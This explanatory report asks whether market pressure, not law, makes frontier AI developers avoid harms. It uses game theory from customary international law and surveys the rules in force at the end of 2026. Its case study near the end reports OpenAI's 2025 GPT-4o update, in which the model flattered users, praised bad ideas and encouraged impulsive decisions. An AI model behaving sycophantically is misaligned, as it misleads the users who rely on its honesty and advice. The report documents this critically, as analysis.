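# Why frontier AI developers avoid some harms without binding rules

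## The question, the developers and the rules they face

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They avoid some harmful conduct that no law forbids, and a common explanation is that safe products are good business. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a car without functioning brakes, which people would not pay much for. Car makers fit brakes because they want to sell cars. Perhaps AI developers keep their systems from doing serious damage for the same reason, and would do so even without legislation.

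People who run AI companies still argue this way. In *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, the president of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that no customer asks for a less safe product. She likens her company's reports on its models' weaknesses to a car maker's crash tests. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) suggest that competition could also lead companies to make more controllable models, even if their motive is profit rather than safety. For example, companies compete to sell coding assistants, and programmers want an assistant that does what they meant. Bryan and Teodoridis grant, however, that social goals often conflict with private incentives.

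Brakes are the easiest case, though. A driver notices bad brakes within a minute, and good ones protect pedestrians as well as the driver at no extra cost. Seat belts took longer to become standard, as *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) recounts. Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin developed the three-point belt, and Volvo let every manufacturer use the patent because it wanted to market its cars as safe. The United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968. Engineers had shown in the 1950s that airbags were workable, but American law did not require them in all new passenger cars until 1998. At every step, car makers argued that buyers would choose safety features if they wanted them. On this account, self-interest was enough to motivate Volvo, but it took legislation to make the features standard.

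AI models may resemble driverless cars more than brakes. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* points out that a driverless car's errors are hidden in its code until long testing reveals them. It predicts that without regulation and clear standards, companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly. This is only a forecast, but it raises the question of whether buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, which the brake example leaves aside.

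The talk *How to develop AI competitively without falling victim to collective action problems* lists three standard incentives to make safe products: the market, liability law and regulation. The question is how much the market can do while the other two are weak. (Rivalry may also weaken the market's own pull towards safety, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).)

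### The developers and the people they depend on

Few companies can afford to compete at the frontier. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and expect the largest training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing as they have. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), a draft bill in the US House of Representatives would have ordered twice-yearly audits of four frontier developers: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Grok). Meta is another, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba work close to the same level.

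These companies sell subscriptions to individuals, contracts to businesses, and metered access to programmers who build their own products on a model. Google and Meta also put their models into services funded by advertising. Where a company's revenue comes from affects which harms would damage it most. In 2025 OpenAI drew more than half its revenue from consumers and Anthropic drew most of its revenue from businesses, so a scandal about chatbots and teenagers would affect OpenAI's sales more directly, while a leak of client files would do more damage to Anthropic.

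A counterparty is someone who deals with the developer and can change the terms without a court order. Customers can cancel. Engineers can resign, and a rival will usually hire them. Investors can refuse to fund the next round or ask for a larger share in return for their money. Developers need investors because the business has consumed so much cash. Fortune reported projections that Anthropic would break even in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computing power that models run on and resell access to the models. Apple and Google can remove an app from the stores most people use to install it.

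Counterparties respond to a reputation for caution. Fortune (2026) judged that the public warnings of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had worked on one audience, mainly engineers, safety researchers, enterprise buyers and investors, whose terms a developer most needs to meet. But counterparties do not always use their power to encourage caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, whose formal duty was to a charitable mission, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest backer. The board gave in, and Altman was back within a week.

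### Who bears the harm

Whether a developer's counterparties will punish a harm depends a good deal on who suffers it. Economists use the term "externality" for the part of a harm that falls on others and does not enter the developer's own accounts. The National traces the idea to the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, who wrote about factories whose smoke drifted over neighbouring homes. The owner's accounts included coal and wages but not the damage to health, which the neighbours bore. AI harms have the same structure, but they are harder than factory smoke to see and to trace to a source.

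Some harms fall on **paying users**. OpenAI has admitted that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long conversation. For example, ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. *The corrosive spread of tech company mentality* (2025) quotes the statement and finds the promised repairs inadequate. The person at risk is a customer. He can leave, he or his family can sue, and other customers will read about it. Someone on a free plan is in nearly the same position, since the developer hopes to earn from him later.

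Other harms fall on **outsiders**, people who have no dealings with the developer. For example, a man might use an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a colleague. He is satisfied with the product, while she suffers psychological and social harm and, because she isn't a customer, can't respond by cancelling a subscription. Bengio and colleagues use such images as their example of a typical market failure, in which the cost of developing a product doesn't include all the harm it does to society.

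A harm can also fall on **society as a whole**. Suppose a model helps a novice make a biological weapon and an epidemic follows. The developer's staff, customers and shareholders would fall ill along with everyone else, so the harm is not purely an externality, but the company would bear only a tiny fraction of the total loss. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. The added safeguards alone do not show whether the companies acted for their own sake or for everyone's.

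Finally, some harms fall on **the developer itself**. The clearest example is theft of a model's weights, the file of numbers that holds what the model has learned. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on that file has a strong reason to protect it. The public has an even stronger one, because a thief can remove the safeguards and use the model to harm third parties.

One event may fall into several of these categories, and a developer's incentives depend on more than who is harmed. For example, a customer who never learns what caused the harm won't punish the developer. According to Bengio and colleagues, private incentives to invest in safety also weaken when a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

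### What the law requires at the end of 2026

In this report, a rule is binding if a court or public authority can enforce it against the developer. Much of what developers do about severe risks comes instead from voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own. One example is the accord that several developers signed at the White House in September 2026.

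The most elaborate promises are safety frameworks, published policies in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the pattern. According to TIME's 2024 article *Inside Anthropic*, the company pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough protections, and hoped to press competitors into similar promises and inspire binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own policies. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set and what happens when a model crosses one.

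Legislatures have since begun to turn some of this into law, and the European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act places duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model on the European market. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and as a last resort order a model off the market. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply.

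In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois' SB 315 will impose similar duties from the start of 2027 and also require independent audits of compliance.

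New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, so on the last day of 2026 only California's law, of the three, actually binds anyone. New York has made its preparations: the state opened a registration portal on 10 November, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports. The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* sets out the main ones:

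- Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model, the developer publishes a transparency report.
- It reports a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that one occurred, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An ordinary wrong answer or malfunction does not automatically qualify.
- A large developer publishes a safety framework, reviews it at least once a year, and sends the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

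Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes the thresholds the developer itself uses. The state thus enforces the developer's commitments but leaves most of their content to the developer. Because the commitments are enforceable, a cautious company lawyer has a reason to promise less.

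The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company classed as large, the maximum for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state can collect penalties, because the Act gives private parties no right to sue for violations.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. At the beginning of December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described the states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. Much of the effort in Washington has gone into overriding state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on them (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), and the White House then tried an executive order against them. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER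 Act, would have barred new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its two sponsors is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive.

Besides these new statutes, AI companies are subject to the same older tort, contract and criminal law as any other company. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows that the RAISE Act leaves existing rights and remedies untouched. Consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, including about safety. New York also requires operators of AI companions to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, and from June 2027 a further law will restrict manipulative chatbot behaviour towards minors. It is uncertain how well general liability fits AI. Bengio and colleagues note that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular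 design choice, and that responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that built the application, the firm that deployed it and the user.

### What no rule limits

None of these laws limits how quickly a developer may train more capable models, so it can train each one as soon as it has the chips and the money. From January, New York will forbid a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026), but a developer can meet this requirement by filing a form and paying a share of the costs. US authorities also have no general power to stop a dangerous release. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a group of business leaders wants Congress to create such a power.

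Developers are nearly as free to use models internally. They use new models for their own coding and experiments, sometimes well before anyone outside sees them. The preamble of the EU's AI Act exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. New York will ask for its summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless the developer and the state agree on another schedule. A model that a company starts using internally on 1 January may therefore not appear in state records until the end of April, and then only in a summary of the company's own assessment. The rewritten FRONTIER Act, which is still a proposal, would add disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues.

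How far binding rules constrain developers therefore varies with the harm. A statute protects a New Yorker who confides in a companion chatbot. The woman in the fake picture has a claim against the man who made it and a doubtful one against the developer. A developer needs no authority's approval to decide whether to train a stronger model this year or next, and the people who can make it hesitate are its customers, staff, suppliers and investors.

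## Restraint from self-interest and its rival explanations

States also sometimes restrain themselves when nobody can make them. Navies at war have often left the enemy's coastal fishing boats alone, for example, and governments rarely arrest one another's ambassadors. Lawyers call such a practice customary international law if states follow it generally and from a sense of legal obligation. Legal scholars have long argued about why states comply even though no court has general power over them and there is no world police force. Their answers are a good starting point for asking the same about AI companies.

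Goldsmith and Posner (1999) argued in *A Theory of Customary International Law* that states follow their interests, not a sense of obligation, and that what looks like obedience to a rule is a by-product. They distinguished four ways this can happen: coincidence of interest, coercion, cooperation and coordination.

### Four reasons to spare a fishing boat

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each decide whether to seize the other's fishing boats. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, except in the table for cooperation.

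In a coincidence of interest, each state is better off sparing the fishing boats, perhaps because a boat is worth less than the cost of sending a warship after it.

| | B spares boats | B seizes boats |
|---|---|---|
| A spares boats | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| A seizes boats | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

A gets one point more by sparing the boats, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Each therefore has a reason to spare them without knowing about a rule or the other's plans.

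Coercion requires a stronger party. Let A be a great naval power whose fishing boats B would like to take.

| | B spares A's boats | B seizes A's boats |
|---|---|---|
| A punishes seizures | 3, 2 | 2, 0 |
| A lets seizures pass | 3, 2 | 1, 3 |

If A did not punish seizures, B would take the boats and get 3 rather than 2. But once B has taken them, A gets 2 by punishing and only 1 by doing nothing. B can therefore expect to be punished and left with nothing, so it spares the boats.

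In cooperation, each state would gain by seizing boats, but both are better off if neither does than if both do. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the numbers are those that Norman and Trachtman, an economist and a legal scholar, use for it.

| | B spares boats | B seizes boats |
|---|---|---|
| A spares boats | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A seizes boats | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the states meet only once, each seizes the other's boats, because seizing earns it 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 2 instead of 1 if the other seizes too. They end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. They can do better if they expect to keep meeting. Suppose that each state spares the boats until the other takes one, then seizes boats in every later round. A state that breaks this truce gets 4 instead of 3 today, but 2 instead of 3 in every round after that. Let δ be the value it puts today on one point in the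 next round. Keeping the truce is then worth 3/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Neither state gains by breaking it if δ is at least ½, meaning that both care at least half as much about the next round as about this one. The truce fails from the start if both know which round will be the last. Neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

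Coordination is easier. For example, both states might be willing to spare coastal boats but have to agree on how far from shore a boat counts as coastal.

| | B uses three miles | B uses six miles |
|---|---|---|
| A uses three miles | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A uses six miles | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Neither state would gain from cheating, because each only wants to use the same line as the other. Once both use three miles, neither will want to change alone.

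Goldsmith and Posner then examined the history of several supposed rules, including those on neutral shipping, diplomatic immunity and territorial waters, and found no single logic behind them. They attributed much of the good behaviour to coincidence of interest, and the rest to coercion or reciprocal cooperation between pairs of states. They did not think the law itself had caused any of it.

One of their cases is "free ships, free goods", the rule that a navy at war leaves enemy cargo on neutral ships alone unless it is contraband, such as weapons. In the American Civil War, the Union undertook to respect this rule. A sense of legal duty would explain that, but so would self-interest. The Union was blockading the Southern ports and could capture neutral ships that tried to slip through, whoever owned the cargo, so it gave up little by sparing Confederate goods elsewhere. That makes its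 restraint look like a coincidence of interest. It could also have been coercion, because seizing the goods would have angered Britain, which had the world's strongest navy and might have entered the war on the Southern side.

### What the critics answered

Guzman (2006) sharply criticizes this way of using history in *The Promise of International Law*, a review of the book in which Goldsmith and Posner developed their theory. He agrees with them that scholars should treat states as rational and self-interested, but he thinks a handful of case studies can't support a theory as sweeping as theirs. A case study can at most suggest that a particular rule failed to influence a particular state at a particular time, whereas one good counterexample would refute the general claim.

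Guzman cites another law professor, David Golove, who reexamined the Civil War disputes between the United States and Britain and concluded that customary law had played a "surprisingly robust role" in them. Golove also objects that Goldsmith and Posner inferred the decision-makers' motives from the events and made little use of the many records that show what those people had in mind. Someone who expects to find self-interest will nearly always find it by this method.

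Norman and Trachtman think part of Goldsmith and Posner's theory is true by definition. Goldsmith and Posner assume that states act only from self-interest, treat law as separate from self-interest, and conclude that law does not motivate states. But a rule can work through self-interest. For example, if other states will trust a rule-breaker less in their other dealings with it, the rule gives states a self-interested reason to comply. Norman and Trachtman accept that law does little in a pure coincidence of interest or under pure coercion, but they doubt that real motives are ever that pure.

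The two sides also disagree about whether large groups of states can cooperate. Goldsmith and Posner accept that two states can cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but doubt that many can. In the published version of their article, *The Customary International Law Game* (2005), Norman and Trachtman see no theoretical reason to rule that out. They argue that cooperation in a large group is plausible if the members are patient, deal with one another often, have other relationships at stake and can see who has cheated. It is hardest where the temptation to cheat grows as more of the others comply. Cartels have this problem, because a member that undercuts the agreed price earns most when all the others stick to it.

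Guzman cites world trade as a case of successful cooperation among many states, though Goldsmith and Posner had used it as an example of failure. Governments in the World Trade Organization and its predecessor cut tariffs in rounds of bargaining, and each cut benefits other members besides the one that asked for it. A government will give one country more than that country gives back, because it also gains from what others concede.

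*Game Theory and Customary International Law*, an earlier response in the Michigan Journal of International Law, examined what game theory can teach about international law. Chinen continued the argument in a short rejoinder, *Afterword* (2001). He imagined ten states forming 45 pairs, with each pair in its own prisoner's dilemma. If most of the pairs cooperate, he argued, the result is as much a general norm as a bargain among all ten would be. He conceded that he had no empirical evidence of his own, while Goldsmith and Posner at least had examples. But he pointed out that nobody knows how many chances to cooperate states have passed up, so even a complete list of the cases that coincidence of interest explains would not show whether they are a large or small share of the total.

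The critics mostly accept the four logics as possible explanations of what states do. They reject the claim that these logics leave no role for law, and there is little evidence for that claim. It is therefore reasonable to apply the same list of explanations to AI companies without assuming that coincidence of interest is usually the right one.

### One withheld model, five explanations

Economists already use the same games to study companies, particularly cartels. Suppose an AI developer has trained a model that is very good at finding security flaws in widely used software. It could sell access tomorrow, but criminals would use the model too. Why would the developer announce that it will hold the model back for three months?

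A developer may hold back a model that criminals could use to exploit software flaws because it fears for its business. Banks and hospitals buy its other models, and many would stop if criminals used this one against them. That would be a coincidence of interest, because the developer would hold the model back even if its rivals released theirs. Or it may have an understanding with a rival that neither will release such a model until software makers have repaired the worst flaws. If each waits only because the other does, that is cooperation. It is coordination if the whole industry waits three months because software makers plan their repairs around that delay, and the developer only wants to follow the same schedule as everyone else. Four months would have worked just as well. It is coercion if the government has warned the company that it will punish an early release.

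The remaining explanation is conviction, which Goldsmith and Posner's scheme excludes. The people in charge may think it wrong to give criminals such a tool, and would withhold it even if they lost money by doing so.

Coercion here means a threat from someone with power over the developer, such as a government that threatens a fine to change what the developer does. Customers can also hurt a developer, but a bank that cancels its contract is protecting itself. The loss of customers, staff or investors therefore falls under coincidence of interest, as part of the developer's ordinary business interest.

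The announcement looks the same from outside in all five cases. The explanations come apart only when circumstances change.

| Explanation | The gain from release rises | A rival releases | The legal threat lifts | New leaders take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence of interest | Releases once the gain exceeds the expected loss of business | Still withholds | Still withholds | Still withholds |
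| Cooperation | Releases once the gain exceeds the value of continued mutual restraint | Releases | Still withholds | Still withholds |
| Coordination | Releases once the gain exceeds the benefit of keeping in step | Releases if most others do | Still withholds | Still withholds |
| Coercion | Releases once the gain exceeds the expected punishment | Still withholds | Releases | Still withholds |
| Conviction | Still withholds | Still withholds | Still withholds | May release |

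If the gain from causing a harm rises enough, a developer restrained by conviction will still avoid the harm, while a developer with any of the other four motives will not. This test therefore can't distinguish those four from one another. A change in restraint when new leaders take over also points to conviction, provided that they face the same customers and laws as the old ones. Outsiders can test for coercion by comparing countries, without waiting for a government to repeal a law. If a developer withholds a product only in countries with strict laws, the law is the likely reason.

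Real cases will be less clear-cut than the table. A rival's release breaks any bargain to hold back, but it also means that criminals can buy a similar model elsewhere, so withholding this one protects fewer people. Even a leader who acts from conviction may then decide that there is no longer much point in withholding it. So a developer that follows its rival has not necessarily been cooperating with it. A developer may also have two reasons to hold back, each sufficient by itself. If both its customers and the government would punish an early release, removing the legal threat won't change its behavior.

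Another difficulty is that outsiders mostly hear about the restraint that companies announce. Chinen's point about missed opportunities applies here too, because nobody outside the companies has a list of the profitable but harmful things that developers considered, or knows how often they went ahead. Norman and Trachtman suggest studying areas where no customary rule has developed, and ask, for instance, why none obliges states to extradite criminals. For AI, this would mean studying the harms that developers did not avoid as well as those they did.

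### The argument in four premises

The claim that safe products are good business is a claim about coincidence of interest. Stated in full, it needs four premises:

1. The harmful conduct would cost the developer something.
2. The expected cost is greater than the gain.
3. The people who decide see this in time.
4. All this holds whatever rivals do, and without any legal threat.

The developer will refrain without a rule if all four are true, and may still refrain for some other reason if any of them is false.

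The second premise is easier to examine with symbols. Let B be what the developer gains from the harmful conduct, compared with the safer course. Let C be what the developer itself loses if others trace the harm to it: customers who leave, engineers who resign, investors who ask for better terms. Fines and damages don't belong in C, because the argument is supposed to work without them. Let p be the chance that C falls due. The developer then refrains if

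pC > B.

Car brakes pass this test easily: B is small, C is large and p is close to 1.

In a less clear case, let D be the total harm to everyone, and suppose that D = 100, C = 30 and p = 0.5, with money in millions of dollars. The developer's expected cost is 0.5 × 30 = 15. It therefore refrains if the gain is 10, but if the gain is 20 it goes ahead, making an expected profit of 5 while doing 100 worth of harm. Restraint would be better for society in both cases, since the harm far exceeds either gain. A self-interested developer thus makes the right choice for society when the gain is below 15 and the wrong one when it is between 15 and 100.

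In these figures, the harm is certain and only its discovery is in doubt. Suppose instead that the harm has a one-in-two chance of happening, and that everyone will know the cause if it does. The expected harm is then 50, and the developer's expected cost is still 15. The developer still goes ahead for a gain of 20, and society would still want it to stop.

D does not appear in the inequality, so if the harm rose from 100 to 10,000 and C stayed at 30, the developer would make the same decision. The harm affects that decision only through how much of it would fall on the developer and how likely that is. To deter the developer when the gain is 20, either p would have to rise above two-thirds or C above 40.

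The same gap can make a developer too cautious. Customers who move to a rival are a loss to the developer but not to society, so C can be larger than D. For example, a chatbot feature might sometimes produce embarrassing but harmless answers, with D = 5, C = 30 and p = 0.5. A developer that could earn 10 from the feature would drop it, although society would be better off with it. Some restraint that looks responsible may be excessive in this way.

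It follows that refraining at a gain of 10 says little about what the developer will do at 20. Nor does a promise to refrain add much if the developer would have refrained anyway. (The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suspected something similar about treaties, which states may keep because the treaties ask little of them.)

The third premise is that the people who decide when to launch a product know the company's expected loss and act on it. A company may have good reason to hold a product back without anyone there realising it before the launch. The inequality also represents the company as one person, but the manager who sets the launch date may gain a bonus from an early release and have left by the time customers complain. For that manager, B is large and C is close to zero.

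The fourth premise rules out restraint that depends on others. Suppose the gain is 10 while a rival waits, but rises to 20 once the rival launches, because customers would otherwise leave for the rival's product. If pC is between 10 and 20, the developer refrains at first and goes ahead later, though the harm has not changed. Models of races between developers describe when this happens. The premise requires that pC > B at the value of B the developer would face if its rivals did not hold back.

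### Are developers ordinary profit maximisers?

The inequality describes a company that counts only its own gains and losses. People disagree about whether this describes AI developers fairly. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Both companies are now public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. A few people make the important decisions, and many of them worried about dangerous AI long before there was money in the field. Those who think the description is unfair argue that a model that leaves out these people's convictions will mispredict their decisions.

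Sceptics can reply that the legal form permits restraint without requiring it, and that companies which need billions of dollars from investors can't ignore profit for long. They can also cite Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, when the staff prevailed over a board bound to the company's mission. But people's motives in that episode are less clear than who had power. Some employees may have been protecting their shares, and others may have thought the board was damaging the mission. Golove's warning about inferring motives from events applies here too.

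Executives' statements about their own motives don't help much either. Fortune judged that Dario Amodei's public warnings have won over the people Anthropic depends on. If so, a company that cared only about profit would have reason to issue the same warnings. The warnings may be sincere, but they are weak evidence of conviction.

Norman and Trachtman use "self-interest" for the pursuit of whatever an actor prefers, including the good of others. By that definition, a chief executive who gives up a billion dollars to prevent an epidemic is acting from self-interest, and conviction is no longer a separate explanation. To distinguish the two, self-interest has to be limited to the developer's own revenue, reputation and stability.

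Even in the narrow sense, the two motives affect each other. Suppose a group of leading engineers would resign over a harmful release, and losing them would raise C from 30 to 50. The expected cost is now 25, so a developer that would have gone ahead for a gain of 20 refrains. The engineers act from conviction, which their employer need not share. A leader's conviction can also work against restraint. If he believes the world will be safer if his company stays ahead, he has a reason beyond revenue to release a model.

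Chinen's rejoinder offers some support for the view that conviction matters. He discusses the "strong reciprocator", a type of person described in game theory and in experiments on individuals, who sometimes acts against self-interest. He gives such experiments more weight than Goldsmith and Posner do in explaining how states behave. Findings about individuals are easier to extend to an AI company than to a state, at least where a few founders are in control. Still, an experiment with small stakes can't show how a founder will behave when billions of dollars are at risk.

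The profit assumption is still a sensible place to start, because it gives definite predictions that can turn out false. Guzman's criticism shows how it can be misused. An analyst who assumes that a developer cares only about profit cannot then present this as a finding. And if the developer gives up a large gain, the analyst can always say afterwards that it must have feared for its reputation. To test the assumption fairly, the analyst would estimate B, C and p before looking at what the developer did. Restraint where B was clearly greater than pC would then need another explanation, and internal messages or board minutes from the time would be better evidence of conviction than the company's public statements.

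## Harms to paying users

Paying customers can take their money elsewhere, so self-interest should restrain a developer most when the harm falls on them. Klein and Leffler (1981) analyzed this incentive in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asking what stops a firm from charging for good quality and delivering bad when no court will enforce its promises.

Their assumptions favour the market. Customers know which firm made the product and share what they learn at no cost. If a firm cheats one customer, all of them know by their next purchase, and none pays that firm for quality again. The managers care only about money, not about honesty for its own sake.

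Klein and Leffler found that even then, the threat of losing customers may not be enough. If competition has pushed the price down to what the good product costs to make, the firm earns no extra profit on future sales and loses nothing when its customers leave. It does better to sell one batch of the cheap product at the price of the good one. Customers who expect this won't pay for quality they can't check in advance, so nobody supplies it. To get the good product, customers have to pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler compare to protection money. The firm keeps its promise only if that premium makes the future profit from honest sales worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

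Spending that a firm can't recover if it closes has a similar effect. A firm that has spent heavily on advertising recovers the money only through later sales, so the spending works as collateral. An AI developer's spending on a training run may work the same way if the model would be worth little to anyone else once the customers had left.

### What a subscriber is worth

Suppose a developer earns $8 a month on each subscriber after the cost of running the model, and discounts future income at 1% a month. A subscriber who never leaves is then worth 8/0.01 = $800. Suppose also that a shortcut, such as skipping some of the tests before a launch, would save $50 per user. The shortcut loses money if it causes more than 50/800 = 6.25% of users to leave. If 10% leave, for example, the developer loses $80 per user, but if 5% leave, it loses only $40. In the inequality pC > B, B is 50 and pC is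 the share of users who leave times 800.

Real subscribers also leave for other reasons. If 4% cancel every month for those reasons, each subscriber is worth only about $154, and about a third of them would have to leave over the shortcut before it became unprofitable. A developer therefore has less reason to treat customers well if it expects to lose them soon. Klein and Leffler find that no price is high enough to keep a firm honest in the extreme case where everyone knows which sale is the last, which is also why the truce over fishing boats failed.

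Growth can strengthen or weaken a firm's incentive to be honest with its customers. Klein and Leffler note that a firm with growing demand has more future business to lose, so a smaller profit margin is enough to deter it from cheating. But they also note that cheating is more profitable when new customers keep arriving who have heard nothing about the firm's past. Both conditions apply to a chatbot that gains millions of users a month.

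*Quality-Ensuring Profits* argues that a firm may keep quality up to retain a few discerning buyers who can recognise it, so not every customer has to be alert. There is also evidence from outside AI that customers punish firms that cheat them, including the economist Jonathan Karpoff's work on corporate misconduct.

### When the customer is a business

Businesses often choose AI models carefully. A bank, for example, can compare several before using one in its customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot then insults someone, the bank takes the blame, and it can press the developer for a better model or switch to a rival.

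In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how such failures harm the organisation that deploys the chatbot. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites, and kept the 68 text conversations that had credible evidence and a public record of all or much of the exchange. When an incident had several consequences for the deployer, they classified it by the most serious one.

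Damage to reputation was the main consequence in almost 90% of incidents, and legal liability in more than 10%. Financial loss was the main consequence in only two cases. In one of them, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot got a fact wrong in a promotional video.

However, deployers often changed nothing after their reputation was damaged. They left the system as it was in 69% of incidents, patched it in 19% and shut it down in 12%. Some of the failures were trivial, so the 69% figure doesn't measure how often deployers ignored serious harm. As Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge, the sample also contains only failures that became public, which probably inflates the share involving reputational damage.

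The study attributed 76% of incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse by users and 9% to other technical faults. A deployer that wanted to prevent a repeat would therefore often have needed a better model. The study did not examine whether deployers complained to their suppliers.

Developers' published research is at least consistent with pressure from paying users. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, dealt with better ways to train models on human judgements of their answers. This training makes a chatbot less likely to offend people and also more useful, and the developer benefits from both. None of the papers dealt with how to use a model safely when its developer can't trust it, a problem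 that few customers had faced. The companies may have done other research that they did not publish.

### The flattering update

Because people like flattery, training a model on human judgements can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or good advice. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. A developer refines a model by having it write answers, scoring them and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited flattery. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

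Before the release, OpenAI A/B tested the new version by giving it to a small share of its users and comparing the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of the employees said users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried the new version and thought it felt off.

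Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company let the user data outweigh the testers' doubts. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

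OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Some users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behaviour even when user ratings were good.

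No law required the withdrawal, and there is no sign of an agreement with a rival, so the likely explanations are self-interest and conviction. OpenAI cited risks to users' mental health, but the public was also ridiculing its product. Either motive would explain why it acted so quickly. The episode shows that a developer can reverse a decision within days when customers notice a fault and complain together, as Klein and Leffler's model would predict.

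The decision to launch fits Klein and Leffler's model less well, because customers in the model want quality and leave when they don't get it, whereas OpenAI's test users liked the fault and came back more often because of it. By the company's own measures, the harmful version would gain business. The people who decided had figures for this gain, but their only evidence of a loss was the unease of some colleagues. The third premise, that the people who decide see the cost in time, therefore fails here.

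The repair was also incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was itself sycophantic. Altman conceded that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT annoyingly sycophantic. But the March version was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. So it removed the flattery users were mocking and kept a milder form that attracted less attention.

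### Users in distress and under age

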